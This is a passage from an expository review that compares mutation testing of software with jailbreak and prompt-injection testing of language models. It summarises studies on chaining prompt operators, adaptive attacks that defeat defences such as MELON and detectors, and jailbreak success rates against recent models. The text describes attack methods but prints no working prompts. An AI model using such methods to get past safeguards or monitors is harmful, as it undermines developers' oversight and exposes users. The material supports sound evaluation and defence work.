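A test with equal amounts detects each change alone but misses the two together, because the errors cancel out. A test with unequal amounts detects all three altered versions. In *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants*, Wong, Meinicke and colleagues (2020) studied combinations that a test can detect only if it also detects each mutation alone. Most of these combined fewer than four mutations, which tended to be in the same section of code.

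A theory by K. S. How Tai Wah explains why such cancellation should be rare. Suppose a program works in two steps, and a fault in step one passes a wrong value to step two. If step two is faulty as well, it masks the error only if it turns that wrong value into exactly the right final answer. Suppose step two has m possible inputs and n possible outputs. There are nᵐ functions it could compute, and nᵐ⁻¹ of them give the right answer for that one wrong value. If all the functions are equally likely, then

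chance of masking on one test = nᵐ⁻¹ / nᵐ = 1/n

With one test and n possible answers, the chance of masking is about 1/n, or 0.1% for 1,000 answers. With two tests, it falls to about 1/n². Wah assumed that each step's inputs and outputs came from the same set. Gopinath and colleagues dropped this assumption and showed that n is the number of possible outputs. The result therefore offers little reassurance about a program that answers only yes or no, because the chance of masking with one test is then one half.

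Combining faults also gives the tests more chances to notice something wrong. Parsai, Murgia and Demeyer (2016), in *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage*, assumed that tests kill a combination whenever they kill at least one of its parts. If the tests kill a share p of single-change mutants, and the chances are independent, then

share of k-change mutants killed = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

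Tests that kill 40% of single-change mutants should therefore kill 64% of two-change mutants. Parsai and colleagues used the formula in reverse on 17 Java projects, estimating p from results for two-change mutants. In classes (units of Java code) with at least ten mutants, the estimates explained about 85% of the variation in the measured values of p.

### The composite fault hypothesis

The original coupling effect applies only to tests that detect every simple fault, which few real test suites do. Gopinath and colleagues proposed a version without this condition. Their composite fault hypothesis holds that if a test detects a fault in isolation, it will, with a high probability they call κ, still detect that fault when others are present.

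They estimated κ using 25 Java libraries. In the latest version of each library, they undid past developer changes one at a time and kept the reversals that caused a test to fail. They randomly combined these reversals into 1,126 pairs. More than 99% of the tests that had detected the separate faults also detected the pairs. Some of this agreement probably reflects the random pairing, since two changes in unrelated parts of a library have little opportunity to mask each other.

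The theory does not cover what Gopinath and colleagues call strong interaction, in which one fault changes the meaning of another. Their example is a function that should swap two values, returning (b, a) when given (a, b). One fault makes it return (a, a) and the other (b, b), but together they make it return (a, b). No one can split the function into two steps with one fault in each. The researchers therefore treat such a combination as a new fault, which tests for the individual faults may or may not detect.

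### Can two failed alterations succeed together?

If a refusal corresponds to a killed mutant, a chain of operators that gets past a model's safeguards corresponds to a pair of faults that mask each other. The customer pays the right price when the two errors in the shop's program cancel out, but a model may still understand and answer a harmful request that two alterations have hidden from its safeguards.

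A jailbreak has to meet two conditions:

success rate = chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of then getting a useful answer

Two operators can each fail alone for opposite reasons. A cipher may hide the request so well that the model cannot read it. Examples that teach the model to read the cipher hide nothing if the request is in plain English. In the invented figures below, each operator makes up for the other's weakness.

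| Alteration | Gets past the safeguards | Then gets a useful answer | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher alone | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Decoding examples alone | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Both | 60% | 50% | 30% |

This resembles strong interaction more than masking, because the chain does something neither operator can do alone. Combining two rewordings that both leave the request obvious would add much less. Operators can also interfere with each other, for instance if a paraphrase garbles a coded message.

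The cipher attack that Maple and colleagues tested combines operators in this way, but it is not clear evidence for the mechanism because its best configuration left every letter unchanged. The software theory cannot rule the mechanism out, because it predicts that masking is rare only when there are many possible outputs, and a safeguard has only two, refuse or comply.

### What 2%, 5% and 30% would mean

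Suppose each of two operators succeeds on 50 of 1,000 harmful requests. Both operators then fail on between 900 and 950 requests, depending on how many of their successes overlap. To measure coupling as Gopinath and colleagues do, a tester would count how many of those requests also fail when the operators are chained.

| Chain succeeds on | Share of those requests that withstand the chain | Meaning for coupling |
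|---|---|---|
| 20 requests (2%) | 97.8% to 100% | Holds, and the operators interfere |
| 50 requests (5%) | 94.4% to 100% | Holds for most requests, but the chain may break new ones |
| 300 requests (30%) | 66.7% to 77.8% | Fails |

If the chain succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker would do better using either operator alone. But 2% is still eight times the 0.25% that Parsai and colleagues' formula would predict if the safeguards had two independent chances to recognise the attack.

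If the chain succeeds on 5% of requests, that average doesn't show whether they are the same requests that one of its operators broke or 50 that neither operator broke. In the latter case, the three attacks together could break as many as 150 requests. If the chain succeeds on 30%, a tester who tried only single operators would have reported a sixth of the chain's success rate.

### Testing 132 pairs of operators

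In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) systematically tested pairs drawn from 12 prompt operators, each an instruction to a language model. Four change the request's form by translating, encoding or paraphrasing it, or by inserting symbols. Three put the request in a fictional scenario, give the model a role, or claim special access. The others make false claims, use faulty arguments, tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, start an answer for it to finish, or show it examples of compliance.

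They began by applying each operator alone to 520 harmful requests and sending the results to a DeepSeek chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. A success required a reply that was both unsafe and relevant to the original request. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Operator | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Faulty arguments | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
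| False claims | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Examples of compliance | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Cipher | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Inserted symbols | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean of all 12 | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

They then applied every ordered pair of different operators to all 520 requests, producing 68,640 chained prompts per model. A pair counted as synergistic only if it passed two tests.

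The persistence test checked whether both alterations were still present in the final prompt. Classifiers built from a language model checked for traces of each operator and agreed with human labels about 92% of the time. Most chains that began by inserting symbols failed completely because the symbols interfered with the next operator. Chains with false claims kept both alterations in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average. For each model, the researchers counted the prompts in which both alterations persisted and dropped the pairs below the median count, which was 134 on DeepSeek.

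The synergy test used only prompts that kept both alterations. To pass, the chain had to succeed on these prompts more often than either of its operators had alone.

Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests. The median rule had already removed about half the pairs, so synergy appeared in roughly 10% to 28% of those that remained. Most pairs succeeded no more often than their stronger operator alone, and many succeeded less often. For example, chains that combined an instruction to ignore earlier instructions with symbols, translation, a cipher or paraphrasing kept both alterations in an average of 338 prompts, but succeeded only 0.76% of the time.

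Some apparent gains from combining mutations came from one strong mutation. Adding a fictional scenario to a weaker mutation raised its success rate, but the combination still succeeded less often than the fictional scenario alone. Bugnot and colleagues list fictional scenarios among the synergistic techniques in their discussion, which does not fit this result.

No pair of mutations worked better than its individual mutations on all three models. Some did on two. When a prompt already used false claims, faulty arguments or translation, adding examples of compliance helped against DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. A tester therefore cannot assume that the dangerous pairs for one model are the same for another.

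### How reliable is the count?

The synergy test may count too many pairs as synergistic because any improvement qualifies, however small. If two operators and their chain all had the same true success rate, the chain would beat both operators by chance about a third of the time or more. Inserted symbols and the instruction to ignore earlier instructions each had a success rate of 0.0% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a chain of the two would have needed only one success to beat them. The comparison is also uneven, since the chain's rate covers only the prompts that kept both alterations, while each operator's rate covers all 520 requests.

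However, the tests exclude some chains that an attacker could use. A chain that succeeds on a few requests that no single operator can break, as in the 5% example, is still useful to an attacker even if it does not raise the average or a classifier can no longer find both alterations.

Bugnot and colleagues chose three models that were already old in 2026 because the safeguards of newer models might have blocked the weaker operators uniformly, leaving little interaction to measure. But a tester would want to rely on coupling precisely when a model refuses nearly every alteration applied on its own. The experiment doesn't settle whether coupling holds for such models.

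It also tested chains of at most two operators, in a fixed order, without using the model's replies to choose the next operator. Testing every sequence of three would take 686,400 prompts per model. *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs* (2025) also found both reinforcement and interference when it paired other techniques, ones that imitate human errors of judgement.

### Attacks that no chain can produce

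For most pairs of these 12 operators, resistance to each alone predicted average resistance to the two together fairly well. The exceptions were too common to ignore, and they differed between models. By comparison, only about one combination in 35,000 escaped detection in Offutt's triangle program. A tester relying on coupling for prompts would need to try at least a sample of chains on the model being tested.

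Even if resisting single mutations always implied resisting their combinations, the results would cover only prompts that the operators can produce. All 12 operators rewrite a single message before the model sees it, so even a long chain of them doesn't test a conversation that adapts to the model's replies. Adding a thirteenth operator would also create 24 new ordered pairs that the results for the original 132 don't cover.

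In Bugnot and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the fictional scenario succeeded 46.6% of the time, while none of the other 11 operators exceeded 13.9% on its own. If the fictional scenario had been left out and coupling had held perfectly among the other 11, their chains would have done no better than 13.9%, and the tester would have had no sign that another simple operator could succeed far more often.

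## In software, does the mutation score predict the detection of real faults?

Offutt's experiment used only artificial faults. For years, researchers had very few real faults they could use to check whether tests that detect mutants also detect programmers' mistakes. Most of their results suggest that test suites with higher mutation scores find more real faults, but researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the number of tests.

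### Thirty-eight faults in one program

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reviews the early evidence, which came from small samples. In 1996, Daran and Thévenod-Fosse compared mutants with 12 real faults in a 1,000-line C program and found that both produced similar errors.

In 2005, Andrews, Briand and Labiche studied eight C programs. Only one, with about 5,900 lines, contained real faults, 38 in total. Test suites detected about the same share of mutants as of real faults. Faults planted by hand were much harder to detect than real ones, so mutants seemed to be the better substitute for real faults.

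In 2011, Namin and Kakarla repeated the experiment on the same program and the same 38 faults, but with a different mutation tool. They found only a weak correlation between the mutation score and the detection of real faults.

### 357 faults with known fixes

Just and colleagues searched the histories of five Java programs for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. From 1,179 candidates, they kept the 357 faults that a test could reproduce and whose fixes they could separate from unrelated changes. Many later studies have used their collection, Defects4J.

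When developers fix a fault, they usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. Just and colleagues counted the fault as coupled to a mutant if this test killed the mutant and the earlier tests had not. A developer who had seen the surviving mutant earlier might have written the same test and found the fault.

| Result | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled to a mutant from common operators | 262 (73%) | |
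| Would need a stronger version of an existing operator | 25 (7%) | two arguments in the wrong order |
| Would need a new operator | 7 (2%) | a missing call that makes special characters safe to display |
| No obvious operator would help | 63 (18%) | an incorrect algorithm |

Of the 63 faults in the last row, 37 involved an incorrect algorithm that the developers had to modify or rewrite, and 7 came from extra code they had to delete.

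The coupling was often slight. In the 258 cases where the new test ran no additional code, it killed only two additional mutants on average, and in about 40% of those cases it killed none.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and compared those that detected a given fault with those that did not. They counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. On average, the suite that detected the fault had the higher mutation score in 66% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the program.

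Adding operators can couple mutants to more real faults. In *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016) added operators that replace a name or value in the code with another from the same project. Together with the usual operators, the new operators produced mutants coupled to 80% of 253 real faults. However, they generated about four times as many mutants as the usual ones.

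### Larger test suites

A suite with more tests is likely to kill more mutants and also to find more real faults. The two could therefore rise together even if killing mutants had nothing to do with finding faults. Suppose a program has one real fault, and a tester draws 400 test suites of two sizes:

| Tests in each suite | Mutation score | Suites | Suites that find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
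| 10 | 35% | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 45% | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 75% | 100 | 80 |
| 100 | 85% | 100 | 80 |

Across all 400 test suites, the correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it finds the fault is 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among suites of the same size, the correlation is 0. For example, if two suites each have 10 tests, one that scores 45% is no more likely to find the fault than one that scores 35%.

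Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) looked for this effect in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* They used 231 faults from Defects4J and 68 from a collection of faults in C programs, and drew thousands of random test suites for each fault. When the suites varied in size, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75, in line with the earlier results of Just and colleagues. The correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when the suites were the same size.

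Two years later, Just and several others rejected this correction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath et al., 2020). They argue that experimenters should not hold the number of tests fixed, because doing so creates unrealistic comparisons. Earlier work had found that small suites with high scores and large suites with low scores were unattainable in practice. Developers normally raise a mutation score by adding tests, which these experiments rule out.

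The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. Mutation scores can help someone guess which of two test suites finds more faults, but they add much less if that person already knows how many tests each suite has.

### Gains at high scores

Even among suites of equal size, those with the highest mutation scores were better at finding faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% with randomly chosen suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites' chance of finding the fault was higher by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 points for the C faults. There was no significant improvement for 93 of the 231 Java faults and 9 of the 68 C faults.

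The correlation can therefore be weak even when the highest scores bring a large benefit. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2017, using real faults from four C projects. Fault detection began to rise significantly only once the scores were fairly high.

A likely reason is that very few mutants are closely related to any particular fault. Papadakis and colleagues measured how similar each mutant was to the real fault by comparing which tests detected them. For half of the faults, at least one mutant had a similarity of 90% or more, but only about 1% of all mutants exceeded 50%. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 2% of the non-equivalent mutants in its data led to tests that revealed the real fault, so a suite could kill the other 98% and still miss the fault.

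Irrelevant mutants can also distort comparisons between testing methods. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) compared eight ways of ordering tests to find faults sooner. On average, results on mutants overestimated the methods' performance on real faults by about 20%. After the researchers removed redundant and very easy mutants, results on the remaining ones underestimated it by about 3%. The method that did best on mutants was not always the best on real faults.

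### Fifteen million mutants at Google

Developers at Google use mutants without calculating a score. When a developer submits a change for review, a tool shows some of the mutants that the existing tests fail to kill, at most one per line and seven per file. The developer can write a test for each mutant or mark it as not useful.

In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed 14.7 million mutants from about six years of this work. Their comparison group was projects whose developers saw only which lines the tests had run.

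The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed along with it. The correlation between past exposure and the average amount of changed test code was 0.9, compared with −0.24 in the other projects. Because this is a correlation with averages, individual files varied much more than 0.9 suggests. The tests also became better at killing new mutants, so fewer survived in files with a long history of mutation testing.

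Teams chose whether to use the tool, and teams that care about testing might have improved anyway. Petrović and colleagues checked some other explanations, such as larger code changes in the projects with mutants, and found these did not account for the results.

They then examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had recently fixed. For each bug, they generated all the mutants they could in the lines the fix had changed, and looked for one that survived the faulty version's tests but not the tests that came with the fix. They found such a mutant for 1,043 bugs, or just under 70%, close to the 73% that Just and colleagues had found in much smaller programs.

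The tool would have prevented each of these 1,043 bugs only if a developer had noticed the mutant and written a test for it that also exposed the bug. The tool also normally shows only one mutant per line, although mutants on the same line usually either all survive or all die.

The researchers read 50 of the 459 bugs without a coupled mutant. They judged that 14 needed a stronger operator and 13 needed a new one, and that no obvious operator would have helped with the other 23. They concluded that mutants help developers check whether code carries out an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the right one.

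Gopinath, Jensen and Groce found in 2014 that most real fixes are larger than a typical mutation. The median bug fix at Google was also larger, changing about 47 lines in three files, although some of those changes may have been unrelated to the bug. Even so, most of the bugs were coupled to a mutant with one small change, so a fault can be much larger than a mutant and still make the same test fail.

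### Mutants written by language models

Traditional operators apply fixed rules regardless of the code's purpose. A language model can write a mistake that suits the program, such as making it count a table's columns when it should count the rows. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite an earlier finding that mutants written by language models detect real faults at 1.8 times the rate of rule-based ones.

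In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared three tools that use language models to generate mutants. Their own tool, SMART, searches 130,000 past bugs for ones in similar code and shows them to the model as examples. They also trained the model on 13,760 mutants coupled to real bugs. The other two tools are LLMut, which gives the model the same examples every time, and LLMorpheus, which gives it no examples.

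The researchers tested the tools on 1,991 real Java bugs, 701 of them from Defects4J. They measured how often the tests that exposed a bug also detected mutants from each tool, and how similar the mutants were to the bug:

similarity = B / √(F × G)

Here F is the number of tests that fail on the mutant, G the number that fail on the real bug, and B the number that fail on both. If 9 tests fail on the mutant, 4 on the bug and 3 on both, the similarity is 3/6, or 50%.

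| Tool | Real bugs detected | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 92.6% | 38% |
| LLMut | 57.9% | 26% |
| LLMorpheus | 32.0% | 10% |

SMART's mutants were the closest to real bugs, but their average similarity was 38%, so many still behaved quite differently. The 92.6% also can't be compared directly with the 73% of Just and colleagues, because most of the bugs came from another collection. Wang and colleagues excluded the projects they tested on from the training mutants, but Defects4J has been public since 2014, so the underlying language models may already have been trained on its bugs and fixes.

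Kiele and colleagues gave language models the existing tests and asked for mutants that would pass them. On two sets of small Python problems, 88% and 79% of the mutants passed the original tests but failed a much larger set of tests. When the models could not see the tests, the figures were 12% and 23%, and for a rule-based tool they were 4% and 6%. Mutants written to pass the tests are good at revealing gaps in those tests. The researchers did not compare these mutants with real bugs, so the mutants may not resemble the mistakes programmers make.

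Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for Java code with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, mutation scores were useful for comparing different models' tests. The number of tests explained little of the relationship between the mutation score and the detection of real bugs, contrary to what Papadakis and colleagues had found.

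*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores (correlation −0.31). The study used no real faults, but its result suggests that the effect of suite size depends on who or what writes the tests.

Zhao and colleagues could not use mutation scores when the models worked from the faulty code. Mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original program, so it would have excluded the tests that exposed the bug.

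### What a similar study of prompts would need

Mutants can help improve tests even when the mutation score is a weak predictor. In Canedo's air traffic simulator, for example, mutation testing revealed a missing check, and writing that check exposed two real faults. A successful mutated prompt is useful in the same way, even if the campaign's attack success rate (ASR) poorly predicts how the model would fare against other attackers.

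Size could also be a confounder in jailbreak testing. If campaigns with more recorded successes also better predict the jailbreaks that users later discover, the reason may be that they sent more prompts. A developer would have to compare campaigns with equal query budgets to find out.

Software researchers could test such explanations because they had collections of real faults. Programmers had made these faults themselves, so the faults didn't depend on the operators under test. Researchers who disagreed could also analyse the same faults differently, as they did with Defects4J.

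A similar study of prompts would need jailbreaks that people found without the tool's operators and developers later fixed. The tester would run the same mutated prompts on the model before and after each fix. If a prompt succeeds before the fix and fails afterwards, the campaign has probably detected that weakness. If this happens for 60 of 200 real jailbreaks, the campaign has detected 30% of them, whatever its ASR.

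Such a study would be harder with language models than with programs. Just and colleagues could remove unrelated changes from a bug fix by hand, but an update to a language model may change many behaviours at once, and nobody can separate them line by line. A mutated prompt might therefore stop working for reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. The tester would also have to send each prompt several times because the model's replies vary.

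Defects4J contains only faults that someone noticed, fixed and could reproduce with a test. A collection of jailbreaks would similarly lack the ones that attackers have kept secret.

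## Do models that resist mutated prompts also resist attackers who adapt?

An attacker whose prompt is refused can study the refusal and try something else. Researchers can measure how much this matters by attacking the same target twice, once with prompts chosen in advance and once as an adaptive attacker, who changes method to suit the target's defence. The adaptive attacker has usually succeeded far more often, even when using a form of mutation.

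### Twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences for language models. Most of these defences had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their original evaluations, which typically used fixed lists of known attacks or general attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues tested ten of the defences against prompt injection and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) against jailbreaks. Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading emails, files or messages that contain planted instructions. The attacks came from four families:

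- Gradient attacks use the model's internal workings to calculate which changes to a text would make the unwanted reply more likely.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it for those that come closest to success.
- Search keeps a pool of candidate attacks and mutates them.
- Human attackers write prompts and revise them by hand.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. These are the best results they describe for the automated ones:

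| Defence | How it works | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the text the model should trust | search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | search | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a protective text, tuned on known attacks | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attacks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
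| StruQ | trains the model on attacks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | trains the model on attacks | search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | a separate detector flags suspicious text | search | 90% to 99% |
| PIGuard | a separate detector flags suspicious text | search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text stops a second model from repeating a secret key | reinforcement learning | over 80% |
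| MELON | runs the agent twice and compares its actions | search | 95% |

The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate against Meta SecAlign was 2%.

Attackers can beat the MELON defence more often when they know how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary in the second run. If the agent takes the same action both times, the planted text probably caused it. Without any information about this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3. Once the researchers described MELON to the model that wrote the mutations, it produced instructions that applied only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

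Adaptive attackers can also exploit the judge. In one test of StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

They left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such an agent would fail however it was worded, because the planted text arrives too late to change the plan. These defences suit only a limited set of tasks.

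### Mutation with feedback

The search attack in these tests was a genetic algorithm that used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to mutate prompts. In each round, Gemini received some earlier attempts, each with the target's response and a score from 1 to 10 from another model, and wrote eight new versions. To keep the pool varied, the algorithm grouped prompts by length and diversity and kept the best one in each group. It stopped after 800 queries.

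GPTFuzzer also uses a language model to rewrite its prompts, but that model never receives the target's reply, and the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Nasr and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no score practically turns such an attack into a random search, because it doesn't show which failed prompts came close to working.

The search used mostly familiar attacks, such as encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. A mutation tool can therefore be a demanding test if it writes prompts for a specific target and adapts to the replies.

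The study gives results for 32 combinations of model and protection, including models with no added defence. A few of them show how little a fixed attack can reveal:

| Protection | Model | Fixed template | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% |
| Spotlighting | Meta SecAlign | 1% | 99% |
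| Prompt Sandwiching | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | Llama 3.3 | 1% | 61% |

A bad result against the fixed template reliably meant a bad result against the search, but a good result was little evidence that the search would fail. In 13 of the 32 combinations, the template succeeded at least 15% of the time, and the search succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. In the other 19, the template succeeded at most 6% of the time, but the search still succeeded 47% to 99% of the time.

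These figures don't show how much of the difference came from feedback. The template was a single text, whereas the search could send up to 800 texts written for the scenario. Nasr and colleagues did not test hundreds of new prompts without feedback for comparison. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the median successful search needed only 13 queries. With eight prompts per round, it succeeded in the second round, after only one round of feedback. Against GPT-5 Mini, the medians ranged from 38 to 110 queries, so feedback probably mattered more there.

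The search attack was used only for prompt injection. Reinforcement learning attacks broke both jailbreak defences, and a gradient attack also broke one of them, RPO.

### What people broke and the search did not

The human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an AgentDojo scenario, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether the attack had worked. Nobody told them which defence the agent had, if any. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, and beat every challenge.

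People and the search attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%). People thus exposed weaknesses in nine scenarios where up to 800 mutated prompts had all failed.

The comparison favours people, though, because many of them attacked each scenario independently, while the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it.

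Nasr and colleagues expect that restarting the search several times would help. But restarts will not help if the search almost never produces the kind of prompt that would work. Without those extra runs, it is unclear in how many of the nine scenarios the search failed through bad luck and in how many it would have kept failing.

The contest also shows why an average success rate is a poor measure of human attackers. Only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching at one setting, but each of those was a working attack. In 17 of 30 comparisons on the same model and task, a larger share of submissions succeeded with a defence than without it. This doesn't necessarily mean the defences weakened the models, because different people with different skills may have attacked the two versions.

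### Jailbreaks of Claude models in 2026

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist many more attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested whether other attacks still worked. The study began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and added Fable 5.1 some months later. It used 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. For three of the four, an open model that does not refuse harmful requests wrote the prompts.

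| Attack | How it makes prompts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | branches out from promising prompts and drops weak ones | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | revises a prompt after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP | rewrites the request once to make it persuasive | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed alterations | encodes, splits or wraps the request in a set way | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

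The PAIR tests covered only about half of the requests. A tester using only fixed alterations would have sent 46,956 prompts to Opus 4.8 and seen 80 successes.

The first and last rows count attempts differently, however. Each of the six fixed alterations per request counts as a separate attempt, while a whole TAP search counts as one. The 80 successes from fixed alterations cover at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of the total, while TAP succeeded on 667, or 8.5%. Counted per request, the gap is at least eightfold, still large but well below the fiftyfold gap in the table. TAP could also send more prompts per request, though (up to 24, if each search started from one prompt).

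The fixed alterations gave some indication of where Opus 4.8 was weak. They succeeded most often on cybersecurity and child safety requests, and TAP also did well on both. But on criminal and economic requests, they succeeded only three times in about 6,100 attempts, while TAP succeeded 11.5% of the time.

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks beat static ones decisively. Much of the advantage seems to come from writing a new prompt for each request, before any adaptation. More than half of TAP's initial successes against Fable 5 came in its first step, when the attacker had seen little or nothing of the model's replies. PAP, which uses no feedback, did almost as well as TAP against Fable 5.1. A different model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, so part of Fable 5.1's higher ASR may be due to that attacker.

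Refusing to engage accounts for some of the difference between the models. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of the TAP and PAP attacks, and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Among the TAP attacks that got a reply, the attack success rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5.

### How the judges decided

One model scored the replies during each attack, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judges rated the reply harmful. The panel confirmed 54.4% of TAP's apparent successes against Opus 4.8 but only 15.5% of PAIR's.

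Across the whole study, the strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the apparent successes and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Requiring all five judges to agree would cut the combined ASR for TAP and PAP from 5.76% to 1.37% on Opus 4.8 and from 2.72% to 0.82% on Fable 5. Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8 under every agreement rule, but the estimate of the remaining risk depends heavily on the rule.

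In a small sample checked by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed replies began like a refusal or a safety lesson, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that reads only the beginning of a reply would miss them. The five judges were given only the replies that the first scorer had flagged, and nobody checked a large sample by hand.

All these rates are far below the 90% or more that Nasr and colleagues reached against most defences. The newer models are probably much harder to break, but the attacks also differed. Franco's attacker was a fairly small open model, TAP had three rounds, and no human attackers took part. A stronger attacker could succeed more often.

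### What developers report about fixed attacks

In its system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns, "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security." *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) quotes the same sentence from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out that September. The reason given is that a model may resist established attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

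The Opus 5 card has results for both kinds of test. The fixed set contains 1,130 prompt injections that people wrote for a public competition and that worked on several models. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, a tool that improves its attacks by search and reinforcement learning. For web browsing, it used attacks by professional red-teamers. These are the results for models using extended thinking and no added safeguards:

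| Model | Fixed set: success within 15 attempts | Coding: success per attempt | Browsing: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 was the least robust model on the fixed set and the most robust on the other two tests. Mythos 5 looked more than twice as robust as Sonnet 5 on the fixed set, but the professionals' browser attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5.

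The tests differ in their tasks as well as in the kind of attacker, so the attacker may not be the only reason for this. A model could be better at ignoring planted text on a web page than in a tool's output. Shade had also developed its coding attacks on earlier models, so even the coding test does not show what an attacker could do by adapting to each new model.

The fixed set can still expose weak models. It succeeded 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. As with the AgentDojo template, a high attack success rate is more informative than a low one.

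None of the browser attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. That matters to people who use the product, but if the red-teamers wrote their attacks without those safeguards in place, the result is only weak evidence that the safeguards would stop attackers who adapt to them.

Attack success can also rise with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from an earlier system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, that covered an agent operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so robustness in one setting did not carry over to the other.

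### Bug bounties

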